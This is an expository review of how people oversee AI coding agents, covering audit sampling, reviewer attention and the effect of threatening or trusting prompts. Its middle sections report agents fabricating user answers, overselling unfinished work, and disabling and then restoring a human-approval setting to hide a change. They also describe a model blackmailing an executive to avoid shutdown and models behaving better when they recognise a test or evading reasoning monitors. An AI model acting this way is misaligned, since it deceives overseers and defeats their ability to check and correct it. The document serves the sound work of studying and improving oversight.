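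Olken also tested monitoring by villagers, sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by too little to distinguish from chance. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that greater participation reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but not in villages with one. They argue that a credible audit can make people less willing to do their own monitoring. Two people who share responsibility for a fleet could likewise each rely on the other's checks.

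### When control puts people off

Monitoring can also make people less willing to work. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired volunteers as manager and worker. The worker started with 120 points and decided how many to give the manager, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker decided, the manager could require a minimum transfer or leave the amount entirely up to the worker.

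When the manager could require a minimum of five points, workers gave up 25.1 on average if the manager didn't require it and 12.2 if the manager did. With a minimum of ten, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, the two averages were about the same, because the higher floor made up for the lost goodwill. Weak control was therefore worse than no control or strong control. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

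The effect seems to be real but smaller than this suggests. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people. Control again discouraged some of them, but usually not enough to significantly undermine its benefits. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs clearly exceeded the benefits. So people react more strongly to distrust when their choices don't affect their pay.

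### What carries over to agents

Ouchi's questions and the informativeness principle are mostly about what the overseer can know, so they apply to agents with little change. Deterrence applies less readily, because it works only if the subordinate knows about the audit, expects to suffer the penalty and wants to avoid it. An agent that starts each session without memories has no record of last week's audit unless its instructions mention it, and an overseer can't fine it. News of a teammate's penalty did reduce cheating in Vaid's experiments, but most agents still cheated.

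Partial auditing achieves much less without deterrence. An employer who audits 20% of expense claims may get honest claims from nearly everyone, but an overseer who audits 20% of an agent's jobs will find at most about 20% of the bad ones. Audits of agents are valuable for the bad jobs they find and for what the overseer then changes, such as the instructions, the tests or the choice of model.

Resentment seems even less likely to carry over to agents, but it shouldn't be ruled out. Language models learned from text in which people complain about distrustful managers, and an agent, like the people on a flat fee, has no money at stake. A concerned overseer can test for resentment by running the same jobs with and without a notice about monitoring.

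Agents do behave differently when they recognise a test, a situation that resembles being watched. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put Claude Opus 4 in charge of an invented company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The gap is large, but the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so it doesn't prove that the belief changed the model's conduct.

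The problem has persisted since Claude Opus 4. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

An overseer who gives agents test tasks may therefore see them at their best. Auditing randomly chosen finished jobs is safer, because nothing distinguished those jobs from others while the agent was working. Telling every agent that its work could be audited may also help, since this might have some of the effect of a threat. Telling only the agents whose work will be audited would bias the sample.

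### How often agents oversell their work

In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and their own work. They looked for overselling, where an agent's messages alone would lead a reader to think the work was more complete or better tested than the full transcript supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript by a detailed set of rules. A case counted as severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live. For each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol made the strongest argument in the agent's defense, then decided whether the verdict should stand.

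Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the sessions in the public dataset. In one, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked why they hadn't received any questions and where the answers had come from.

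Severe cases of a related problem, in which the agent weakened a check on its own work, occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions. One agent was working on a project whose settings required a person to approve each change. It switched off the requirement, added its code and switched the requirement back on. Someone who inspected the settings afterwards would have found nothing wrong, so output control fails in this case and the log of commands is essential.

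These percentages are rough. The researchers called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, which would make the rate too low. They also had trouble detecting lies by omission, because the judge must read the entire transcript to establish that something is missing. Omitted obstacles of the kind OpenAI describes could easily go uncounted. On the other hand, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about review that agents could break. An overseer's own rate could be much higher or lower than 1.8%.

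### How many jobs to audit

Even so, 1.8% is a useful figure for planning. If each job has that chance of containing a severe case, and an auditor recognises every case they see, the chance that n random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.018)^n.

If 1.8% of items are problem cases, 100 audits have about an 84% chance of catching at least one. If the auditor recognises only half of these cases, the detectable rate drops to 0.9% and the chance to about 60%.

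| Random audits | Chance of finding a case if the auditor recognises all | If the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 9% |
| 50 | 60% | 36% |
| 100 | 84% | 60% |
| 200 | 97% | 84% |
| 300 | 99.6% | 93% |

An overseer who closely checks ten jobs and finds no problems has learned very little. A clean sample of 100 is better evidence, but a fleet with problems in 3% of its jobs would still pass such an audit about one time in 20, even with a perfect auditor. If the auditor recognises only half of the problems, a fleet with a 6% rate would pass just as often.

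Finding one case is also much easier than finding them all. A thousand jobs at this rate contain about 18 severe cases, and perfect audits of 100 jobs chosen at random will find fewer than two of them on average. Random audits are therefore a poor way to stop a particular bad change from going live, but they are good for estimating how often something goes wrong and for discovering kinds of failure that the overseer hadn't thought of.

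For that purpose, the overseer has to consider what each job could damage. An audit is worth the time if

chance of a severe case × share recognised × damage prevented > cost of the audit.

Suppose an audit takes 15 minutes and catches half of severe cases. If severe cases occur at a rate of 1.8%, the audit is worthwhile only if one would do damage equivalent to more than about 28 hours of work. In most prototypes the damage would be well below that, but in a change to a payment system it could be far above it. The formula resembles the deterrence condition, but it applies even if the agent doesn't know or care that anyone is checking. The audit does have to happen while the damage is still preventable.

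Combining targeted and random audits usually makes sense. Suppose 50 of those 1,000 jobs change a system that customers use. An overseer who audited 100 jobs at random would check only about five of them. Auditing all 50 before the changes take effect, and using the other 50 audits on a random sample of the remaining jobs, would be better. The random sample is still useful because the overseer may be wrong about which jobs are dangerous, just as the Indonesian auditors never looked at who was being hired.

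### Control over what becomes permanent

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who had to solve these problems without being able to audit the code. She had no formal training in software and used agents to build a system that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

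She let agents write the code and do most of the technical review, but kept control at the points where their output became lasting or consequential. Nothing went live without her approval. Agents could propose lessons for the rulebook that later sessions would read, but she decided which ones went in. The agents had no access to production data, so protecting it didn't depend on their following instructions.

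She used output control for features she could see, trying each page in a private copy of the system before release. This worked well. The serious problems were in things she couldn't see, such as whether a backup was usable. For those, she had to rely on reports from other software.

Some of that software was misleading. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate from only the checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks return no result and 76 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows a 95% pass rate, although only 76% of all the checks passed. A missing result should count as a failure until someone finds out why it is missing.

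The operator came to distrust passing tests and recreated old faults to check that the tests failed when they should. An overseer can likewise plant known faults in finished work to estimate the share that an auditor recognises, which greatly affects the results in the table. If the auditor finds 10 of 20 planted faults, the right-hand column applies. Human auditors need this test as much as software does, because their attention lapses.

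Ferris and Bonilla also compared the checks she had accumulated with four outside sets of security guidance that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the system is secure. A single case also can't show whether her methods prevented more faults than others would have. The agents that built and reviewed the system came from the same family of models, so they may have missed the same faults.

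The most damaging incident came from a monitor with too much authority. It mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and disrupted the practice's operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. If the monitor had only been able to send alerts, the operator would have spent a few minutes reading a false alarm.

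## Whether the human overseer catches errors

The value of an audit depends heavily on the share of faults the overseer recognises, and that share can be low even when all the evidence is on the screen. To catch a fault, the overseer has to open the right file, read the faulty part, still be paying attention, know enough to see that something is wrong, and trust their own doubts over the agent's report of success. If each of these five steps has an independent 90% chance of success, the overseer catches only 59% of the faults (0.9⁵).

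### More output than anyone can read

Agents write messages and logs, as well as code, faster than people can read them. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3, so an hour of continuous output takes between six and nine hours to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

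*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software firm as output grew, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged, or accepted by the company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

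The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human review increased, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number that reviewers commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, and most of the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. Pull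 requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

People who run fleets seem to get even less review from colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI were formally reviewed by someone other than their author, compared with under 30% of those from fleet operators. The rate for fleet operators was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so part of the gap reflects who these people are and what they work on. The measure also leaves out any checking operators do before submitting their agents' work.

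### What the revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts, or changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. The revert rate depends on how many faults the authors make as well as on how many the reviewers catch, so this result does not show that the lost human review was unnecessary.

Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Then 4% of all changes go live with a fault. If better tools cut the share of faulty changes to 5% but hurried reviewers catch only 20% of them, the figure is still 4%. The revert rate could therefore stay the same even though review had become much worse.

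A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and undo the change rather than repair it. The figures therefore exclude undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. More reassuringly, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

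The flat revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It is weak evidence of whether the remaining reviewers would catch a serious fault.

### Attention over a long watch

An overseer who reads the evidence can still miss errors if their attention has lapsed. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He found that people watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarises research finding that the decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it occurring in the first 15.

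*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, describes an experiment in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of its pointer and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. People who worked without interruption detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. Both effects were much smaller in a group that was interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes.

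Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tired watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see it just as well but want more certainty before reporting it. Klein and Feltmate also take seriously the simpler possibility that people look away or start thinking about something else. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who has become reluctant to raise doubts might benefit from being asked to list even weak ones, but that won't help someone who was daydreaming when the fault appeared.

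These findings apply most directly to an overseer who watches agents live, because Mackworth's signals were brief and observers couldn't look at them again. A reviewer can reread code, but will do so only if something makes them suspicious.

### Rare faults

Even alert searchers tend to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same tendency.

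Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They also seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Another proposed cause is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where the target appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. Some misses may also happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it by mistake. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their last answer removed the problem in some easy searches but not in harder ones.

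Better agents should make faults rarer, so each remaining fault may be harder to catch. Wolfe's figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If an overseer reviews 1,000 jobs and half are faulty, a 7% miss rate lets 35 faults through. If a much better agent gets only ten jobs wrong, a 30% miss rate lets three through. The overseer is better off with the better agent, but missed faults have fallen only about 12-fold while faults have fallen 50-fold. If the overseer then trusts the agent with jobs where a failure does 12 times as much damage, the missed faults will do about as much total damage as before.

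The problem may be worse for rare kinds of failure. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Agents fail in many ways, so a particular kind of failure can be extremely rare even when failures in general are not.

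The percentages probably won't carry over to code review, which involves following an argument rather than glancing at a picture. There is still reason to expect some effect, because both kinds of reviewer have to decide when to stop looking, and a long run of clean results makes stopping early seem safe.

### Trust in an agent that is usually right

People who rely on an automated system check it less. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that this complacency arises when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone supervising a fleet of agents is in this position. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

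The review also covers automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems that an imperfect decision aid didn't flag, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions don't prevent this. This bias matters for some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A fault that the tests don't cover is then unlikely to get any human attention.

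Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted in their code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. The study attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review and 11% to trust built up through routine use. Deliberate sabotage is presumably harder to spot than an honest mistake, so 94% probably overstates how often developers miss ordinary faults. The response to the warnings is more worrying, because those developers did not have to find the problem themselves.

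### Knowing what to look for

An attentive and sceptical overseer may still not know what a fault would look like. Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents do ordinary scientific tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four components:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of its actions as well as its results
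- control over what it may do and how
- intervention in time to stop or repair a failure.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say that the builders of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

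To audit finished work, an overseer needs a readable record of it and must understand the proper method. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. On other data, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

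Live monitoring requires a few signals that a person can interpret in time to act. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the two lines did not move in opposite directions, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is quick and sensible, but it misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

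Steering, which combines control in advance with joint planning, requires the overseer to anticipate what could go wrong. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much of the method to specify in the prompt. When they specified little, the agent had to work out its own method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. A detailed prompt meant the researchers had already done much of the thinking, and one researcher worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

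All this comes from one laboratory that was building tests for agents, so its members were looking for faults and knew the science well. Most overseers have less time and less knowledge of what they are checking. (Passi also worked on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the similarity between the two accounts of oversight is not independent confirmation.)

### Remedies that researchers have tested

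Mackworth found that urging watchers to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways of forcing people to search more carefully that also failed to get rid of the rare-target problem: delaying their answers, dividing the image into two halves, and showing them which areas they hadn't looked at.

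There is better evidence for planting faults. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Each searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, both with and without 50 extra displays. Many or all of the extra displays contained a T, and the students learned afterwards whether one had been there. The extra displays helped them find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that planting targets helped because it made targets seem more common, and that the planted targets had to resemble the real ones. Planting Ts did much less to help people find an O.

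An overseer who plants only broken calculations in finished work should not expect reviewers to get better at spotting missing permission checks. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A software team would also have to remove every planted fault before release.

Planting faults can slow reviewers down and lead them to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planting targets with adding a second reader, keeping the number of images per person the same. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from clear ones did not convincingly improve. In the first of the two experiments, they also took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image was clear, compared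 with 13.5 seconds for people working with a second reader. This is probably a good trade for a payment system, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed fault may be very expensive, but it is a poor one for a prototype.

The evidence on second reviewers is mixed. Some experiments found that two people reduced the rare-target problem, but Wolfe and colleagues found that two searchers tended to miss the same targets. *Errors in visual search* offers a partial explanation. People miss clearly visible targets mostly at random, but more of their misses on hard-to-see targets are consistent.

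A second reviewer is most useful when they know different things from the first, and the same applies to a second AI model. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults purely by chance, only 9% will get past both. But if 20% of faults are of a kind neither reviewer knows how to recognise, and chance accounts for the rest of each reviewer's 30%, about 21% will still get past both. Sharing the work may not reduce complacency either, since automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

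When experimenters asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, the rare-target problem disappeared. It returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target. Asking a reviewer to identify the most doubtful part of a change may direct attention to the right place, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to reject it.

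Automatic checks are the best remedy for faults that someone can specify in advance, and they run the same way on the thousandth change as on the first. But they don't seem to solve the problem of volume for human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to concentrate on. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties of volume, although the researchers caution that heavy workloads may lead people to adopt it. Since many developers accepted malicious code despite a warning, a serious finding should probably block a change until someone deals with it.

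### Remedies that are still proposals

The research on breaks suggests rotating reviewers and limiting how long they work at a stretch, but the experiments used dials and lights rather than code, so it is unclear how much either measure would help someone supervising a fleet. Moving between agents may provide some of the interruptions that kept people alert in the laboratory, but it also creates the competing demands that make people complacent, and using too many tools is itself tiring. A sensible compromise would be to review for 20 or 30 minutes without answering other agents, then stop and do something else.

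Smaller code changes should be easier to understand than large ones. Dividing images didn't improve searches, which is a reason for some doubt, but searching images doesn't test the advantage of being able to hold a whole change in mind. Splitting one large change into ten also doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read.

Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They also want organisations to give overseers enough time, training and authority to stop an agent. A paper by He and colleagues recommends setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that no person has examined. Neither set of recommendations has experimental support yet. A company could test them by planting faults and comparing the share that reviewers find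 before and after it changes how they work.

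## Whether threats, rewards and encouragement improve the work

Even carefully organised human review misses some faults, so it would help if agents made fewer of them. Managers try to reduce faults by motivating workers, and some people now try this with AI. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* and found no reliable benefit.

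### What motivates workers

Rewards can reduce people's interest in a task. In an experiment the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971, students solved puzzles, and some received a dollar for each solution. In a later session without pay, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. Deci and Richard Ryan explain such results with self-determination theory, which holds that people do their best work out of interest in the task itself (intrinsic motivation), and that this interest depends on autonomy, competence and connection with others. A reward can make people feel controlled, so that they come to see the task as something they do for money. This effect, usually called crowding out, mainly applies to tasks people already enjoy, so it is not a reason to avoid paying for dull work.

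Crowding out, in which people lose interest in a task once they stop being paid for it, probably matters little for agents, even if a promised reward affects them in some other way. It happens because people remember having been paid, and an agent that starts each session without memories won't remember a tip its overseer offered yesterday.

Managers also motivate people with words. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which 165 lower-level managers explained how they had got what they wanted from a superior, a colleague or a subordinate. Researchers reduced the 370 tactics in their answers to eight kinds, and later expanded the list to 11. These include rational persuasion (giving reasons and evidence), ingratiation (flattery), exchange (offering something in return) and pressure (demands, threats and frequent checking).

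Lee, Han and colleagues (2017), in *How do I get my way?*, combined 49 samples covering 8,987 people. Pressure was associated with worse outcomes, while rational persuasion, flattery and several other tactics were associated with better ones. Only rational persuasion was associated with better outcomes under all the conditions they examined, such as whether people were trying to influence a boss or a subordinate. The link between pressure and worse outcomes may arise partly because managers threaten workers who are already doing badly.

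A textbook from Open Education Alberta describes three ways people respond to attempts to influence them: they may resist, comply reluctantly, or commit to the request and actively support it. Much of a manager's skill goes into avoiding resistance. AI agents rarely resist an ordinary request, so an influence tactic is useful only if it improves their work.

### Why wording might affect an agent

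An agent has no wage or career to lose, so a threat of replacement can't work on it as it works on an employee. The threat might still have an effect, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. Some grasp of emotion helps the model predict it, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, but they can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. In the situations they don't cover, the model draws on what it learned about people.

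Suppose that in a model's training text, people under threat tend to produce hurried, defensive work, while people who feel trusted tend to explore and admit mistakes. A threat in a prompt could then make hurried, defensive work more likely, whether or not the model feels anything.

There is good evidence that models represent emotions internally. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each. These patterns depend on meaning as well as emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed with the dose, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

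The researchers also artificially strengthened some patterns while the model chose between tasks. Strengthening "blissful" as the model read a task raised that task's score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With that increase, the model would choose a task about 77% of the time instead of 50%. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce the rate from 50% to about 15%.

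The rest of the argument is still a hypothesis. Changing a model's internal activity directly is a much stronger intervention than typing a threat, and preferring a task is different from doing it well. Testing whether threats lead to worse work requires actual prompts.

### Threats and tips on exam questions

Meincke and colleagues compared a plain prompt with eight variations, including offers of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, threats to punch the model or report it to HR, and a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. Five models answered each of 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times per prompt.

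On the science questions, five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the differences were generally small. On the engineering questions, ten were significant, with some scores higher and others lower. The cancer story raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points, but the researchers treat this as a quirk of that model. Another prompt, an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials, sharply lowered the engineering scores of two Gemini models because they engaged with the email instead of answering the question.

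The researchers also report that the prompts changed results on single questions by as much as 36 points, and that there was no way to predict which questions would benefit. Some of these swings are probably luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 tries with the same prompt will have scores at least 36 points apart about once in 65 comparisons, and the science questions alone provided 7,920 comparisons. Chance differences are smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong.

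*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) found larger effects, though they varied by model. The researchers gave four models 570 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, ten times in each of seven tones. The threats included "I will destroy you", and the flattering prompts told the model it was never wrong.

| Model | Correct with no added wording | With a threat | With flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
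| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 60.5% |

Testing only one model can mislead, since threats appeared to help Gemini 2.5 Flash a little but seriously harm ChatGPT-5-nano's performance. Small tests can also mislead. In an earlier study with 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o scored 84.8% when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions. On the larger set, the scores were 81.2% and 81.0%.

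If threats made a model try harder, it might also write more before answering. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy and output length over ten runs. Threatening prompts produced about 1.5% more tokens than neutral ones, and accuracy was 88.7% compared with 87.8%. Polite prompts produced 12% more tokens, with the same accuracy as threatening ones. Rude prompts produced the fewest tokens and the highest accuracy, 89.0%. These differences are small and don't suggest that threats make a model try much harder.

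Expressing an emotion to a model without threatening it makes little difference to its answers. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing the user's fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed very little, though it varied more on questions about social situations.

### Influence tactics in programming

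Exam questions leave little room for careless work, since the model only has to pick an answer. Code can be correct and still be insecure or hard to maintain. Deaconu and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for seven influence tactics, with two versions of pressure, and compared them with a plain request. In the pressure prompts, they told the model that it had no choice and that poor work would have "very negative consequences". In the flattery prompt, they praised the model for problems it had supposedly solved.

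Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, produced over 123,000 answers to LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and nearly 57,000 to SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that involve repairing real open-source software.

On the puzzles, both versions of pressure led to fewer correct solutions than the plain request and more low-severity warnings from a code security scanner. Every tactic lengthened the prompt, but only pressure significantly reduced correctness, so length can't fully explain the drop. In one example, a small Llama model solved a puzzle correctly and documented its code when asked plainly, but gave a wrong solution with hardly any comments under pressure.

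The choice of tactic had a small effect, accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in correctness that the other factors left unexplained. On the repair tasks, tactics had no significant effect on correctness, while the choice of model accounted for about 11% by the same measure. An overseer worried about quality should therefore consider the choice of model before the tone of the prompt.

The null result on repairs is weaker evidence than 57,000 answers would normally provide. The statistical tests used only one run of each prompt, or at most about 22,000 answers. Measurements also differed between runs by 27% on average, compared with about 1% for the puzzles, so the tests could easily have missed a small effect of pressure. Unlike an agent, the models had only one attempt at each task and couldn't test or revise their work.

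Rational persuasion, the most dependable tactic with people, didn't significantly improve the code either. But the prompts gave only generic reasons, such as keeping the system stable. If a manager explains that an import must not skip records because each one is an unpaid invoice, the worker learns how to handle a record that fails. An agent could use that information too, even if it doesn't work any better when told that the work is important.

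The results also don't fit well with the idea that threats elicit a particular style of work learned from the training text. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive wording may go with shorter, more task-focused answers. Pressure did reduce comments on the puzzles, but it produced longer code on the repairs. The researchers suggest the code was longer because urgency leads a model to be exhaustive and prevent further requests. That is possible, but the hypothesis then accounts for both shorter and longer answers, so it doesn't predict much.

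In a Google study, *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, along with Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. Neutral prompts got the best average score for correctness, 5.88 out of 10. Threats lowered the score by 1.5%, or only about 0.09 points. Politeness lowered it by 4.7%, about three times as much, and sarcasm by 9.0%. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that kind treatment produces better work.

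Tone seems to have had more effect on how the models treated the user. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose by 82.5% with sarcasm and 36.4% with politeness, while threats made the models 52.9% more defensive. These are relative changes, so they may be small in absolute terms if the starting scores were low. They matter mainly because a defensive or flattering report could make the work harder to audit.

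### A debugging test of trust and fear

*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) tested "PUA prompting" on agents that could explore a codebase, which is closer to how overseers use them. PUA stands for "pick-up artist", which became Chinese internet slang for emotional manipulation, including by employers. PUA prompts threaten an agent with replacement to make it more thorough. According to WUJI, a collection of them has gained over 13,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. WUJI's own version includes the lines "Asking = weakness" and "Passive = fired".

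WUJI gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging and code-review jobs, based on real bugs in a program of about 3,000 lines. In Study 1, the agent did each job once with no added instructions and once with NoPUA, a prompt WUJI wrote to express trust. Study 2 added the fear-based prompt and repeated all nine jobs five times with each of the three prompts, making 135 sessions. "Hidden" problems are those the task description did not mention. The figures below are averages for a set of nine jobs in Study 2.

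| | No added instructions | Trust-based prompt | Fear-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Hidden problems found | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |
| All problems found | 69.0 | 83.0 | 73.8 |

WUJI concludes that trust produces depth and that fear is "motivationally inert". The trust-based prompt did clearly better than no added instructions and led to more steps than the fear-based prompt. But its lead over the fear-based prompt on hidden problems could easily be chance, since a gap that large would arise about a quarter of the time if the two prompts were equally good. The fear-based prompt also did 10% better on hidden problems than no added instructions, and five sets of jobs per prompt are too few to rule out a modest benefit from fear.

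The more serious problem is that the trust-based prompt also includes a five-step debugging method and a framework for moving from the immediate task to the wider system. An agent that follows a method for tracing a bug through several files will probably take more steps, whatever the prompt's tone. WUJI acknowledges that the study doesn't separate these components, and even writes that "structure produces rigor".

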